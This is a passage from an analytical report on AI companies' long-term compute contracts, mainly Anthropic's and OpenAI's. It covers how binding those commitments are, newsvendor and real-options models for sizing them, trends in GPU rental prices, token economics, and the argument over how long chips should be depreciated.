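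*Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) points out that the numerical thresholds for what a company must disclose about a customer or a deal depend on one year's business or a single transaction. A very large ten-year contract can therefore fall below a threshold in its first year, when the supplier has delivered very little.

### OpenAI's contracts and everyone else's

AIStockWire counts $1.57 trillion of signed contracts for AI computing power, and OpenAI and Anthropic account for about 89% of it.

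| Buyer | Signed contracts | What is known about cancelling |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $730.4 billion | $688 billion on undisclosed terms; $42.4 billion partly cancellable |
| Anthropic | $671.5 billion | $441.7 billion non-cancellable; about $218 billion partly cancellable |
| Microsoft | $70.9 billion | None marked non-cancellable |
| Meta | $65.2 billion | None marked non-cancellable |
| All others | about $32 billion | None marked non-cancellable |

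Microsoft and Meta build many of their own data centres, so these contracts cover only part of their AI spending. Microsoft also rents some of the capacity it sells to others. Part of its $70.9 billion may therefore pay for machines that OpenAI or Anthropic uses under an Azure contract, in which case the $1.57 trillion includes the same computing twice.

OpenAI's $688 billion matches the sum of its Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon deals. CoreWeave's three contracts account for $22.4 billion of the partly cancellable amount, which leaves $20 billion for Cerebras. The Cerebras figure is well above the value the press reported in January, so the companies may have expanded the deal.

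The tracker is therefore much better evidence of Anthropic's commitments than of OpenAI's. Google, Amazon and Microsoft account for $276.2 billion of Anthropic's non-cancellable total, and Anthropic described those minimums in a filing for which it is legally responsible. The other $165.5 billion is close to the $161.2 billion of Broadcom-related equipment leases in Anthropic's draft prospectus, and probably consists mostly of them. Nobody has published similar terms for OpenAI's $688 billion.

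OpenAI has also told investors how much it plans to spend on compute, which as of August 2026 was about $750 billion by 2030. It was aiming for 30 gigawatts of capacity. The plan is close in size to the $730.4 billion of signed contracts, but the two don't cover the same spending, because some contracts, including Amazon's, run past 2030 and the plan can include capacity that OpenAI hasn't ordered yet. OpenAI can cut the plan at any time, without the negotiation that cutting a contract would require.

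### Four grades of commitment

The contracts fall into four groups, depending on what it would take for the developer to avoid paying.

| Grade | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Owed regardless of use | $276.2 billion to three cloud companies; about $125.2 billion for the Broadcom chip lease | Possibly much of the $688 billion |
| Cancellable on notice | Up to $120.5 billion to SpaceXAI | Unknown |
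| Conditional on delivery | Up to $44.6 billion to Nscale; $34.9 billion to Lambda; $150 billion to $175 billion outside the official total | Unknown |
| Announced only | Parts of a $50 billion data-centre plan with Fluidstack that it has not yet put under contract | Planned spending beyond its signed contracts |

Even the firmest grade assumes that the supplier delivers working capacity.

Anthropic said in the November 2 amendment that $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion came from agreements that someone could already terminate or that depended on conditions such as financing, a site or a permit. These agreements account for only $4.3 billion of the $69.8 billion due in the first twelve months, so the near-term payments are much firmer than the later ones.

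The $213.8 billion must exclude the SpaceXAI agreements, although SpaceXAI, Nscale and Lambda add up to a similar $200 billion, because two months of payments to SpaceXAI would exceed $4.3 billion. The agreements are probably counted elsewhere because neither company could yet use its right to give notice. Nscale and Lambda account for $79.5 billion of the $213.8 billion, and most of the rest is probably leases on sites whose owners still need money or permits.

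Subtracting the $213.8 billion leaves $681.6 billion. If that includes SpaceXAI at its full value, as seems likely, removing it leaves about $561 billion that Anthropic would owe even if it didn't need the capacity. The contracts that AIStockWire marks as non-cancellable come to $441.7 billion, excluding data-centre leases. So probably $440 billion to $560 billion of the $900.9 billion is binding, or roughly half to two-thirds.

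A contract can also become more or less binding over time. Lambda has missed the deadline to secure a lease for its facility, so Anthropic can now terminate that contract, as the analyst Nick Patience noted on the day of the stock market listing. Nscale's contract will become firmer if Nscale finds the money and delivers the machines. The same is true of the Google and AMD purchases that Anthropic leaves out of its total. If every supplier delivered everything and nobody cancelled, Anthropic's commitments would total $1.05 trillion to $1.08 trillion.

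## Why commit years ahead, and how much is it sensible to commit?

Anthropic's compute commitments grew from about $105 billion to $900.9 billion in less than a year, mostly for capacity that will arrive in 2027 or later. Signing that early secures the capacity at a lower price, but requires guessing how much customers will want several years from now.

### What a developer gains by signing early

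A developer that runs short of compute can't count on finding more. Anthropic describes the market as "intensely competitive", and Forlini points out that it competes for chips with the cloud companies that supply it. Google, Amazon and Microsoft need compute for their own AI products and could serve themselves first. According to *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Anthropic also states that demand for its compute has historically exceeded its capacity.

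The quantities are large even compared with what the whole industry builds. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic's Mega Data Center Sprint ahead of its Mega-AI IPO*, puts Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts for 2025 and 5 gigawatts for 2026, and expects it to reach 9.5 gigawatts the year after and pass 15 in 2028. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in early 2026 that the whole industry was probably building 10 to 15 gigawatts that year. Anthropic's increase of 3.6 gigawatts in 2026 would be roughly a quarter to a third of that. A buyer that large is unlikely to meet its needs from capacity left over by other customers.

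Much of this capacity doesn't exist when a developer signs for it, and lenders want a tenant before they pay for construction. Epoch AI found that the owners of five sites intended for Anthropic had borrowed about $15.2 billion against expected rent to build 1.43 gigawatts of data-centre space. The lenders also relied on Google's promise of support. Anthropic announced the plan behind these sites when its annualised revenue was less than $9 billion. If it had waited for more revenue before committing, the lenders would have had no rent to lend against.

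Developers also fear losing customers. At the New York Times DealBook Summit in December 2025, Amodei described this as the main risk of buying too little compute, according to Sources' *Anthropic's AI bubble 'YOLO' warning*. Parekh puts the gain from opening capacity a month early at $1.3 billion. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026) values each lost GPU-hour at its rental price, which offers a way to check such figures. The rental price is probably a minimum for an AI developer, because a company whose own use of the chips was worth less than the rent would do better to rent them out.

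Most of the evidence that compute shortages drive customers away comes from the developers themselves. Mowshowitz attributed Anthropic's slower third quarter mainly to the quality of its models, not to a shortage.

The price advantage of committing is easier to document. *Shaved Ice* (Stokely, Nadgir and colleagues, 2025) compared the prices of ordinary cloud servers at Amazon, Microsoft and Google for the data company Snowflake. A one-year commitment cut the hourly price by 27% to 37%, and a three-year commitment cut it by 50% to 55%. Paying by the hour therefore cost about 2.1 times as much as committing for three years. AI chips are a different market, and Anthropic hasn't published the equivalent ratio for its own contracts.

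### What short-term compute cost Anthropic

Anthropic's revenue rose from $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $17.0 billion in the third, but its operating result went from a profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, described this as a swing back into loss. By Rijo's figures, the company had also lost about $1.7 billion in the first quarter, so the second was the only profitable quarter of the three.

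Anthropic attributed the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of more expensive short-term compute and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a donation-matching programme. Without the donation charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, so the loss is a poor measure of what the short-term compute cost.

A better measure is the adjusted operating margin, which fell from 19% to 15%. Anthropic attributed the drop mainly to short-term compute, according to Cape Fear Advisors. On $17.0 billion of revenue, four percentage points is about $0.7 billion. Compute spending also rose from 48 to 58 cents per dollar of revenue.

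Buying the extra capacity may still have been the right decision. Anthropic's compute bill rose by about $4.3 billion from one quarter to the next, while its revenue rose by $5.4 billion. The comparison is rough, because some of that revenue would have come in anyway and some of the compute went to research. But turning customers away could easily have cost more than paying the higher price.

It is also possible that Anthropic ordered too much. When it signed the first SpaceX deal in May 2026, its annualised revenue had passed $47 billion, about five times the figure five months earlier. Much of the new capacity arrived in a quarter when growth was slowing. Anthropic's compute bill grew by 77% that quarter and its revenue by 47%. Either a shortage that forced it to pay high prices or an order that was too large could explain the difference.

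Anthropic says it buys short-term compute "during periods of high demand". It plans to replace this compute with cheaper long-term capacity as its own leased facilities open.

### The newsvendor rule

A developer reserving compute faces much the same decision as a newsvendor who must choose how many papers to buy each morning before knowing how many people will want one. The newsvendor loses money on unsold papers, and also when customers find the stand empty. *Mathematical Modeling of a Cognitive Continuum Digital Shadow for Large-Scale, Cross-Facility Workflows* (2026) uses this problem as its introductory example of planning under uncertainty.

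Let Cu be the loss from each unit the developer is short, and Co the loss from each unit that sits idle. F(q) is the probability that demand turns out to be q or less. If the developer reserves one more unit beyond q, it avoids a loss of Cu with probability 1 − F(q), because demand turned out to be higher. With probability F(q), the extra unit sits idle and loses Co. It is worth reserving more until the two expected amounts are equal:

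(1 − F(q)) × Cu = F(q) × Co, which gives F(q) = Cu / (Cu + Co)

Suppose a reserved GPU-hour costs $2, earns $4 when customers use it, and resells for $0.50 when they don't. The developer loses $2 of profit on each hour it is short and $1.50 on each idle hour. The rule gives 2 / 3.5, or 0.57, so the developer should reserve enough hours to meet demand up to the 57th percentile of its forecast.

If the developer can rent extra capacity at short notice for $3, it can still serve the customer when it runs short, earning $1 instead of $2. Cu falls to $1, and the answer drops to 1 / 2.5, or 0.40.

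To convert the rule's percentile into a quantity of chips, the table below assumes a median forecast that demand in two years will be six times today's level, with a one-in-ten chance that it will be less than four times and a one-in-ten chance that it will be more than nine times. It also assumes that demand is lognormal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve.

| Assumptions | Cu | Co | Percentile | Capacity to reserve (today's demand = 1) |
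|---|---|---|---|---|
| No short-term capacity on offer | $2.00 | $1.50 | 57th | 6.4 |
| Short-term capacity at $3 | $1.00 | $1.50 | 40th | 5.5 |
| Short-term capacity at $3, no resale | $1.00 | $2.00 | 33rd | 5.2 |
| Short-term capacity at $3, idle chips do research worth $1.50 an hour | $1.00 | $0.50 | 67th | 6.9 |
| No short-term capacity on offer, each hour earns $13.60 | $11.60 | $1.50 | 89th | 8.8 |

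The no-resale case is realistic for a cloud contract. *Possible Futures for Cloud Cost Models* (2025) describes online marketplaces where companies that own GPUs resell spare hours, but these markets "do not obviously include major cloud vendors". A developer can use spare compute for research instead of reselling it, but the value of that extra research is hard to estimate, and the amount it is sensible to commit depends heavily on the estimate.

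The $13.60 comes from Anthropic's results for the first half of 2026, when its revenue was about 6.8 times what it spent on serving customers. At that ratio, an hour of compute that costs $2 would bring in about $13.60. That is an average, and an additional hour would probably earn less. Still, a developer with margins like these and no way to buy more compute at short notice would have good reason to reserve far more than its median forecast of demand.

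If the developer can rent extra hours at $3, the $13.60 no longer matters, because the developer keeps the sale either way and running short costs it only the $1 difference in price. The case for very large commitments therefore depends on short-term capacity being unavailable. Anthropic found $5.0 billion of short-term capacity in one quarter, although most of that probably came from a single supplier, SpaceX.

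If a committed unit costs 1 and an on-demand unit costs 2.1, each unit of shortage costs the customer only the extra 1.1 (Cu), because they would have paid 1 for that unit under a commitment anyway. Each idle unit costs 1. Total cost is therefore lowest when the customer reserves a level that demand stays below 52% of the time. Stokely and colleagues overstate Cu by using the full on-demand price of 2.1, which raises the figure to about 68%.

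### How growth errors compound

The forecasts behind these percentiles are very uncertain. Cape Fear Advisors projects that Anthropic will take in $81.7 billion over the four quarters after September 2026 if its slowdown continues, or $193.6 billion if it keeps up the third quarter's pace. Compute takes more than a year to arrive, and the forecast error grows over that time.

Suppose a developer expects demand to triple each year and reserves nine times its current capacity for two years from now. If demand only doubles each year, it will need four times its current capacity, and 56% of what it reserved will sit idle. The same mistake would leave a third idle if it had reserved one year ahead, and about 70% if it had reserved three years ahead (8 units used out of 27).

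With the prices from the newsvendor example and short-term capacity at $3, the developer's profit would be as follows, taking today's demand as one GPU-hour:

| Capacity reserved | Demand doubles twice, to 4 | Demand triples twice, to 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | $8.00 | $13.00 |
| 9 | $0.50 | $18.00 |

The larger reservation earns $5 more if demand triples and $7.50 less if it doubles, so it is the better choice only if the developer thinks tripling is at least 60% likely. The newsvendor rule gives the same answer, since the highest acceptable chance that demand falls short is 40%.

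Even the worst outcome in the table is a small profit, but only because the table leaves out research, salaries and the developer's other costs.

### The risk of ruin

The newsvendor rule counts every dollar of loss equally. A newsvendor who buys too many papers can try again the next morning, but an AI developer that can't pay its suppliers may go out of business.

Suppose the developer uses as much compute for research as for serving customers. Following the 40% answer, it reserves 5.5 units for each, at a total cost of about $22. If demand is only 4 units, the 10th percentile of the forecast, revenue is $16, and the developer has to find the other $6 elsewhere or default. To survive that scenario without savings, it can reserve at most 8 units, 4 of them for customers.

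That is a large cut, from the 40th percentile to the 10th. In the newsvendor model, reserving only up to the 10th percentile makes sense if an idle hour costs nine times as much as an hour of shortage. Here that would be $9, but the direct loss on an idle hour is only $1.50. The other $7.50 is what the developer is implicitly willing to pay to avoid bankruptcy. A developer with a lot of cash can reserve more because it can survive a bad year.

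### Amodei's rule, and what Anthropic signed afterwards

Amodei described almost the same reasoning at the DealBook Summit. Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year for three years and was heading for $8 billion to $10 billion at the end of 2025. He didn't know whether it would reach $20 billion or $50 billion the next year, but he had to decide immediately how much compute to buy for 2027. He said Anthropic wanted to buy an amount it felt confident about "even in the 10th percentile scenario", and that its margins determined its room for error. Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Some Tech Firms Too Risky With AI Spending* (2025) reported that he called the choice a "real dilemma".

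*Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) draws on the same appearance and warns that too much capacity could hurt smaller companies, such as independent AI labs, and possibly the wider financial system, while too little would hold back a market that may well keep growing quickly.

Amodei gave a worked example on the Dwarkesh Podcast a couple of months later. If Anthropic's annualised revenue of about $10 billion kept growing tenfold each year, it would reach $1 trillion at the end of 2027. On that forecast, Anthropic could order $1 trillion of compute a year for five years, or $5 trillion in total. But if revenue reached only $800 billion, "there's no hedge on earth" that could save the company. Fivefold annual growth would have the same result, as would tenfold growth that came a year late. He therefore favoured commitments in the hundreds of billions and accepted that Anthropic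 would miss some sales if revenue did keep growing tenfold.

He also had an incentive to sound careful. In both interviews, he contrasted Anthropic with unnamed competitors, some of whom he accused of "YOLOing", or gambling recklessly.

Events in 2026 fit his account fairly well. Anthropic's compute bill for the third quarter was $9.9 billion, of which $5.0 billion was short-term. The rest comes to about $19 billion a year, close to the low end of the revenue range he gave in December. Revenue was far higher, about $68 billion a year by the third quarter, and Anthropic bought the extra compute it needed at short notice. The match could be partly luck, since Anthropic signed several long contracts during 2026 and may already have been using some of that capacity.

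The contracts it has signed since then are much larger, but so is the company.

| Date | Commitments | Annualised revenue | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | $104.8 billion | about $9 billion | 12 |
| June 2026 | $587.0 billion | $46 billion | 13 |
| November 2026 | $900.9 billion | $68 billion | 13 |

(The first two totals are approximate, and the revenue figures for June and November are four times the most recent full quarter's.)

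Anthropic has committed about the same amount relative to its revenue each time it has made a commitment, but a constant ratio becomes riskier as growth slows. With the same ratio, a company growing tenfold a year will bring in more than its entire backlog of commitments within two years, while a company growing 50% a year will need about five.

A harsher test is to assume that revenue stops growing. From October 2026 to the end of 2030, Anthropic would take in about $288 billion. Its contracts would cost $451.6 billion, and its other expenses, excluding the donation charges, would be about $96 billion at the third quarter's rate. Even after using the $131 billion it had in hand and the $79 billion from its stock market listing, Anthropic would be about $50 billion short. It could save roughly that much by giving SpaceX notice in early 2027, if the $451.6 billion includes the SpaceX contract,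 as seems likely.

So Anthropic could probably survive four years of flat revenue, but only barely, and it would have no money for new contracts. Zero growth is a pessimistic assumption for a company whose revenue rose 47% in one quarter, and in that sense Amodei's claim to be planning for bad scenarios is fair. But most of the protection comes from investors' money, and the margins he emphasised would almost disappear. A fall in revenue, for example because a competitor's models stayed ahead for a year, would be much worse.

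Amodei told CNBC on November 19, 2026, that Anthropic's compute needs were difficult to predict, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says predicting compute demand is difficult* (2026).

### OpenAI's case for building ahead

In a post on X in November 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, defended OpenAI's commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. He called the risk of having too little computing power "more significant and more likely than the risk of having too much". He argued that OpenAI had to start at once because large infrastructure projects take a long time to build, and said it was already limiting how much customers could use its products and holding back new features because it lacked compute.

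Altman made two claims that are separate in the newsvendor rule. "More significant" means that each unit of compute OpenAI lacks costs it more than each unit it has spare (Cu is larger than Co), and "more likely" means that demand will probably exceed OpenAI's planned capacity. If both are right, OpenAI should reserve more than its median forecast. Neither claim addresses the risk of ruin, although Altman accepted in the same post that OpenAI should be allowed to fail if it got this wrong.

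Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, argued in January 2026 that more compute would have brought in customers faster. As evidence, she cited the growth of OpenAI's compute and revenue, which had both roughly tripled each year from 2023 to 2025. She may be right, but compute and revenue would also grow together if OpenAI bought more compute whenever its revenue rose.

OpenAI and Anthropic have differed less in their spending than in their statements. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, found that OpenAI's compute spending has roughly tripled each year. Anthropic, which presents itself as the cautious company, has increased its spending faster, from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in a single quarter of 2026. It started from a smaller base, and its revenue has also grown faster.

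OpenAI's recent sales have tested Altman's argument. Its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, the same as two months earlier, and revenue for the quarter was running nearly 20% below internal projections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). Two flat months are weak evidence about demand in 2029. But if OpenAI ordered capacity to match those projections, it now has more than its paying customers need.

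### The value of waiting

Both companies' arguments leave out the option of waiting a year and signing when the developer knows more. McDonald and Siegel (1986), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, worked out how much this option is worth when an investment can't be undone, and Dixit and Pindyck (1994) built a general theory on the idea in *Investment under Uncertainty*. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) applies the theory to companies adopting AI. In all three, an investment that looks slightly profitable today isn't good enough, because making it gives up the chance to learn more first.

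In the standard version, the investment costs I, and its value V drifts up and down at random. The company should wait until V reaches a threshold V*:

V* = I × β / (β − 1)

β = ½ − (r − δ)/σ² + √[((r − δ)/σ² − ½)² + 2r/σ²]

Here r is the safe interest rate, σ is how much V typically varies in a year, and δ is what the company loses each year by waiting, as a share of V. If r and δ are both 4% and σ is 20%, β is 2 and the threshold is twice the cost, so the company should wait to invest in a $10 billion project until it is worth $20 billion. AI demand is much less predictable than that, and with σ at 40%, the threshold rises to about 3.7 times the cost.

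Few AI developers would accept that advice, and reasonably so. A δ of 4% suits an empty plot of land, which can be developed next year instead. A developer that waits a year for chips loses a year of sales and its place in the queue, and it may permanently lose customers to a competitor. If δ is 30%, with σ still at 40%, the threshold falls to about 1.3 times the cost. Waiting still has some value, but a 30% margin over cost is enough to justify signing.

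Competition also lowers the threshold. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) traces a line of research that combines the value of waiting with races between rival companies. One paper it cites, Grenadier (2002), found that companies invest sooner as the number of competitors grows, until the extra margin they require before investing nearly disappears.

Competition doesn't make demand more certain, though. If every developer signs early because the others do, they could all have idle chips at the same time. The $0.50 resale price in the newsvendor example would then be too optimistic, because the likely buyers would also be trying to sell.

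A developer can keep some of the value of waiting by committing in smaller steps. Stokely and colleagues found that Snowflake's demand grew by about 58% a year but fell in 37% of weeks. When they simulated new commitments every week, forecasting the trend saved little money, because Snowflake could adjust at the next purchase. Forecasting mattered much more when purchases were further apart. An AI developer that waits 12 to 18 months for its chips can't adjust nearly as quickly, but it can still spread out its purchases.

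Anthropic does something like this by reserving buildings first and choosing the chips later. According to Epoch AI's figures, the five buildings needed about $10.6 billion of loans per gigawatt, while the lenders committed $34.5 billion for a little over a gigawatt of chips. If those proportions are typical, Anthropic commits to only about a quarter of the combined cost when it reserves a building. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* counts such an arrangement as an option only if the company has a real right to decide later and a limit on what it can lose. Anthropic can decide later how many chips to buy, but it could lose ten or twenty years of rent on an empty building.

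## What will compute reserved today be worth in later years?

A reserved GPU-hour has two values, which can move in opposite directions. The market value is what the developer would pay to rent the same chip for an hour when the reserved hour is used. The earning value is what the developer can make from the hour by selling its models' output. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) similarly distinguishes what a buyer would pay for a chip today from what the chip earns inside its owner's business.

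Developers usually charge businesses by the token, a fragment of text that a model reads or writes. The earning value is therefore:

earnings per GPU-hour = tokens produced in a busy hour × price per token × share of hours sold

Suppose a chip produces 4 million tokens in a busy hour, the developer charges $3 per million, and customers use 60% of the hours. Each reserved hour then earns $7.20 on average. If the developer pays $2.50 for it, $4.70 is left for research, staff and other expenses. That margin stays the same if the chip's hourly market price drops to $1, but it shrinks if customers leave, even when other companies' demand for chips is high.

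### Rental prices since 2023

The H100, from Nvidia's 2022 Hopper generation, has the longest public price record. The table uses figures from SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. The contract column gives the middle of the price range for one-year rentals in the research firm's surveys. The composite is an average across the whole cloud market, weighted toward the largest cloud companies.

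| Period | One-year contract, per GPU-hour | Composite, per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | $3.05 | no figure |
| Second half of 2023 | $2.98 | $6.62 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $2.00 | $3.91 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | $1.95 | $3.34 |
| October 2025 | $1.70 | $2.84 |
| January 2026 | $1.78 | $2.82 |
| March 2026 | $2.35 | $2.80 |
| April 2026 | $2.40 | no figure |

One-year rents fell by 44% between early 2023 and October 2025, or about 21% a year. They then rose by 41% in six months.

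The rise surprised most of the industry, which had expected H100 rents to keep falling as Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips arrived, because those do the same work for much less money. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* attributes the rise partly to demand from users of Anthropic's Claude Code and of open models such as GLM and Kimi K2.5, which anyone can download and run. Supply also tightened. Memory prices were heading for four or five times their level of a year earlier, server makers raised prices by more than their costs had risen, and some operators delayed or cancelled new clusters.

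The composite hardly moved during this squeeze, probably because cloud companies seldom change their on-demand prices and instead run out of chips when demand is strong. SemiAnalysis lists on-demand H100s as sold out from February 2026, so a new customer could see a price of $2.80 and be unable to rent one.

Rents have risen further since the spring. A separate H100 index from the data company Silicon Data fell from $3.06 in September 2024 to $2.36 in June 2025, according to Crosley (2025), in *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse*. It recovered to $2.64 by late May 2026. On November 21 it was $3.10, slightly above its level two years earlier, as Silicon Data's *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)* shows. On the same day, the A100, a chip from 2020, rented for $1.64, and the B200, from the Blackwell generation, for $6.94.

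B200 rents have risen the most. On an index run by Ornn, a competitor of Silicon Data, they rose from $2.31 in early March 2026 to $4.95 in late April, and the venture investor Tunguz matched the jumps to releases of new AI models. According to Silicon Data figures reported in TMTPost's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*, B200 rents rose between May and November by 28% on the spot market, 22% on 12-month contracts and 14% on 24-month contracts. Rents on longer contracts usually rise less when renters and owners expect part of an increase to fade.

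These indexes can show the direction of prices but not what a particular renter should pay. *SDH100RT SDB200RT Silicon Index* compares two H100 indexes that ended May 2026 within a cent of each other, though one had climbed steadily and the other had spiked to about $3.20 and crashed. In mid-October, completed rentals from neoclouds averaged $2.74 an hour while the middle advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The two figures come from different samples, and customers often pay less than the advertised price.

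### How fast chips and software improve

Over several years, the rent on an old chip should follow the cost of doing the same work on a new one. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that AI chips' performance per dollar was improving by around 30% a year. At that rate, the same computing gets about 23% cheaper each year, which is close to the 21% annual fall in H100 rents up to October 2025.

Chip owners seem to expect something similar in future. Nishball, Cheang and Fong (2026), in *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity*, put the price of a GB300, an upgraded Blackwell chip, at $6.75 an hour on a one-year rental and about $4.00 an hour on a six-year rental at a fixed price. For the two to cost the same over six years, the one-year price would have to fall by about 22% a year. Owners who rent year by year should earn a little more on average to compensate for the risk, so they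 probably expect a decline closer to 20%.

Software has improved faster than hardware. Epoch AI found that the computing needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. *AI Token Futures Market* (Xing, 2026) reports that the price of output as good as GPT-4's fell from about $60 per million tokens in early 2023 to less than $1.50 two years later, a decline of about 84% a year. It attributes the drop to more efficient models, better chips and a price war among new entrants. A 2025 Epoch AI study found faster declines for most of the abilities it tracked, with prices dropping 9-fold to 900-fold a year depending on the task.

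Those figures track the price of a fixed level of capability. A customer who switches to the best model with each release saves far less, and a developer that keeps releasing better models doesn't have to sell its tokens at the price of a three-year-old model.

In Xing's model, the number of tokens a dollar buys depends on hardware efficiency multiplied by software efficiency, divided by the cost of energy. A developer that leases a rack for five years fixes the rack's hardware efficiency for that period. Rivals can rent newer chips, but better software can still raise the output of the developer's older ones.

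### A fixed price while the market moves

Suppose a developer rents a chip for five years at $2.50 an hour, the market price on the day the contract starts. It pays $109,500 for 43,800 hours. If the market price then falls by 25% a year, it drops to $1.88, $1.41, $1.05 and $0.79. A company that rents the same chip one year at a time pays about $66,800 over the five years.

| Market price | Renting year by year | Fixed at $2.50 | Effect of the fixed contract |
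|---|---|---|---|
| Falls 25% a year | $66,800 | $109,500 | $42,700 more per chip |
| Stays flat | $109,500 | $109,500 | none |
| Rises 10% a year | $133,700 | $109,500 | $24,200 less per chip |

At 100,000 chips, the difference in the top row comes to about $4.3 billion.

H100 rental prices fell and then rose. A developer that signed a three-year contract at $2.98 an hour in the second half of 2023 would have paid about $78,200 per chip, against about $61,500 if it had signed a new one-year contract each year at the prices SemiAnalysis reported. A developer that fixed its price at the low of $1.70 an hour in October 2025 would have been paying 29% less than new customers by the following April.

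The example also starts both renters at the same price, which makes the long contract look worse than it usually is. At the GB300 prices, a developer that fixes a rent of $4.00 an hour for six years pays about $210,200 per chip. If one-year rents start at $6.75 an hour and fall by 25% a year, renting year by year costs about $194,400. The fixed contract costs only 8% more, even though the market price has dropped to $1.60 by the sixth year. The long-term price is already discounted for a steep decline in rents, so the developer overpays only if rents fall by more than the discount covers.

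### Profit on a contract above the market price

A developer can make money on a chip even when it rents the chip for three times the going rate, because customers pay for what the model produces, and the rent doesn't affect how useful that output is. The next table starts from the chip that earns $7.20 an hour, assuming that better software raises its output by 60% a year and that customers keep using 60% of its hours.

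| Price per token | Earnings per hour, first year | Earnings per hour, fifth year | Five-year earnings | Left after $109,500 of rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls 37.5% a year | $7.20 | $7.20 | $315,400 | $205,900 |
| Halves each year | $7.20 | $2.95 | $212,000 | $102,500 |
| Falls by two-thirds a year | $7.20 | $0.58 | $129,300 | $19,800 |
| Falls 84% a year | $7.20 | $0.03 | $84,300 | a loss of $25,200 |

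When the price per token halves each year, the developer earns $2.95 an hour in the fifth year on a chip that costs it $2.50, so the contract is still profitable. But if the market rent has fallen to $0.79 by then, a competitor with a similar model could cut the price by about 70% and still cover its rent. The developer's profit would then depend on customers continuing to prefer its model.

If token prices fall by two-thirds a year, the chip is profitable only in the first two years and earns less than its rent from the third. The developer would keep running the chip, since it owes the rent either way and earning $2.05 an hour is better than earning nothing.

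The bottom row uses Xing's rate. It shows the case of a developer that keeps selling the same level of ability for five years while others catch up, which is why a developer with long contracts has to keep improving its models.

Earnings depend just as much on the share of hours sold. If that share falls from 60% to 30%, earnings halve in every row, and the developer whose token price halves each year loses about $3,500 per chip.

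### How many years is a chip good for?

The companies that own the chips face the same uncertainty, which has led to a public argument about their accounting. An owner spreads a chip's cost over its useful life, the number of years the owner expects to use it. *GPU Depreciation Explained* (Sean, 2026) gives the example of $1 billion of servers, which cost $333 million a year over three years or $167 million a year over six. The company spends the same cash either way, but the longer life makes its early profits larger.

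In November 2025 Michael Burry, the investor made famous by *The Big Short*, accused Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet, Amazon and Oracle of overstating the useful lives of their chips to inflate their profits. He estimated that they would understate depreciation by about $176 billion from 2026 to 2028, which would inflate Oracle's 2028 earnings by 26.9% and Meta's by 20.8%, according to *The Useful Life Question*. He called the practice "one of the more common frauds of the modern era" and argued that the chips would be obsolete in two or three years, according to Blockworks' *The useful lives of machines*.

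Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, disagreed at the DealBook Summit in November 2026, saying that software can keep old hardware productive for longer. MBI Deep Dives' *The Shape of Compute Curve* quotes a neocloud executive who said the company still used GPUs that it had fully depreciated. Both executives have an interest in hardware being seen as long-lived. The companies Burry criticized had the same interest when they set their depreciation schedules, but they didn't all change those schedules in the same direction.

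| Company | Useful life of servers | Effect on a year's costs |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, 2022 | four years to five (networking equipment: five to six) | $3.6 billion less depreciation |
| Amazon, 2024 | five years to six | $3.2 billion less |
| Amazon, 2025 | six years to five for some servers and networking equipment | $1.4 billion more |
| Meta, 2025 | extended to 5.5 years for most servers and network equipment | $2.92 billion less |
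| CoreWeave, 2023 | five years to six | $20 million less |
| Alphabet | generally six years | no recent change |
| Microsoft | two to six years | no recent change |

The Amazon dollar figures come from Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes*, and the rest come from Sean. Amazon's 2025 reversal is the best evidence for Burry's view. Amazon knows how its own machines age, the change reduced its profits, and it attributed the change to the faster pace of technology, particularly in AI. It also retired some equipment early, at a cost of about $920 million in the last quarter of 2024, according to Behind the Balance Sheet. Amazon did all of this well before Burry's posts. But it shortened the useful life of only some of its equipment, and to five years rather than three.

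Meta lengthened its depreciation schedule for servers on the same day that Amazon shortened its own. Both may be right, since Amazon rents servers to customers who can ask for newer ones, while Meta uses its chips for its own work, such as ranking advertisements.

Rental prices are evidence against the view that AI chips last only two or three years, at least for chips old enough to judge. The A100 still rents for $1.64 an hour six years after its introduction. SemiAnalysis found owners renewing H100 contracts at the same rates customers had agreed to two or three years earlier, some of them through 2028. CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (December 2025) proposed rental prices as a test, because strong demand for old chips should be reflected in their rents. H100 rents were still near their lowest when it was published.

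CITP also noted that an old chip is worth almost nothing, regardless of its book value, once its electricity and cooling cost more than its output is worth. The H100 is far from that point. Including its share of the server and cooling, it draws a bit more than a kilowatt, so at ten cents per kilowatt-hour it costs about 15 cents an hour to run, and it rents for $3.10 an hour.

A shortage of power could lead owners to retire chips sooner. Nvidia rates the A100 at 400 watts, the H100 at 700 and the B200 at 1,000, so at November prices they bring in about $4.10, $4.40 and $6.90 an hour per kilowatt. An owner that can't get more electricity could earn about 70% more by replacing A100s with B200s, not counting the cost of the new chips.

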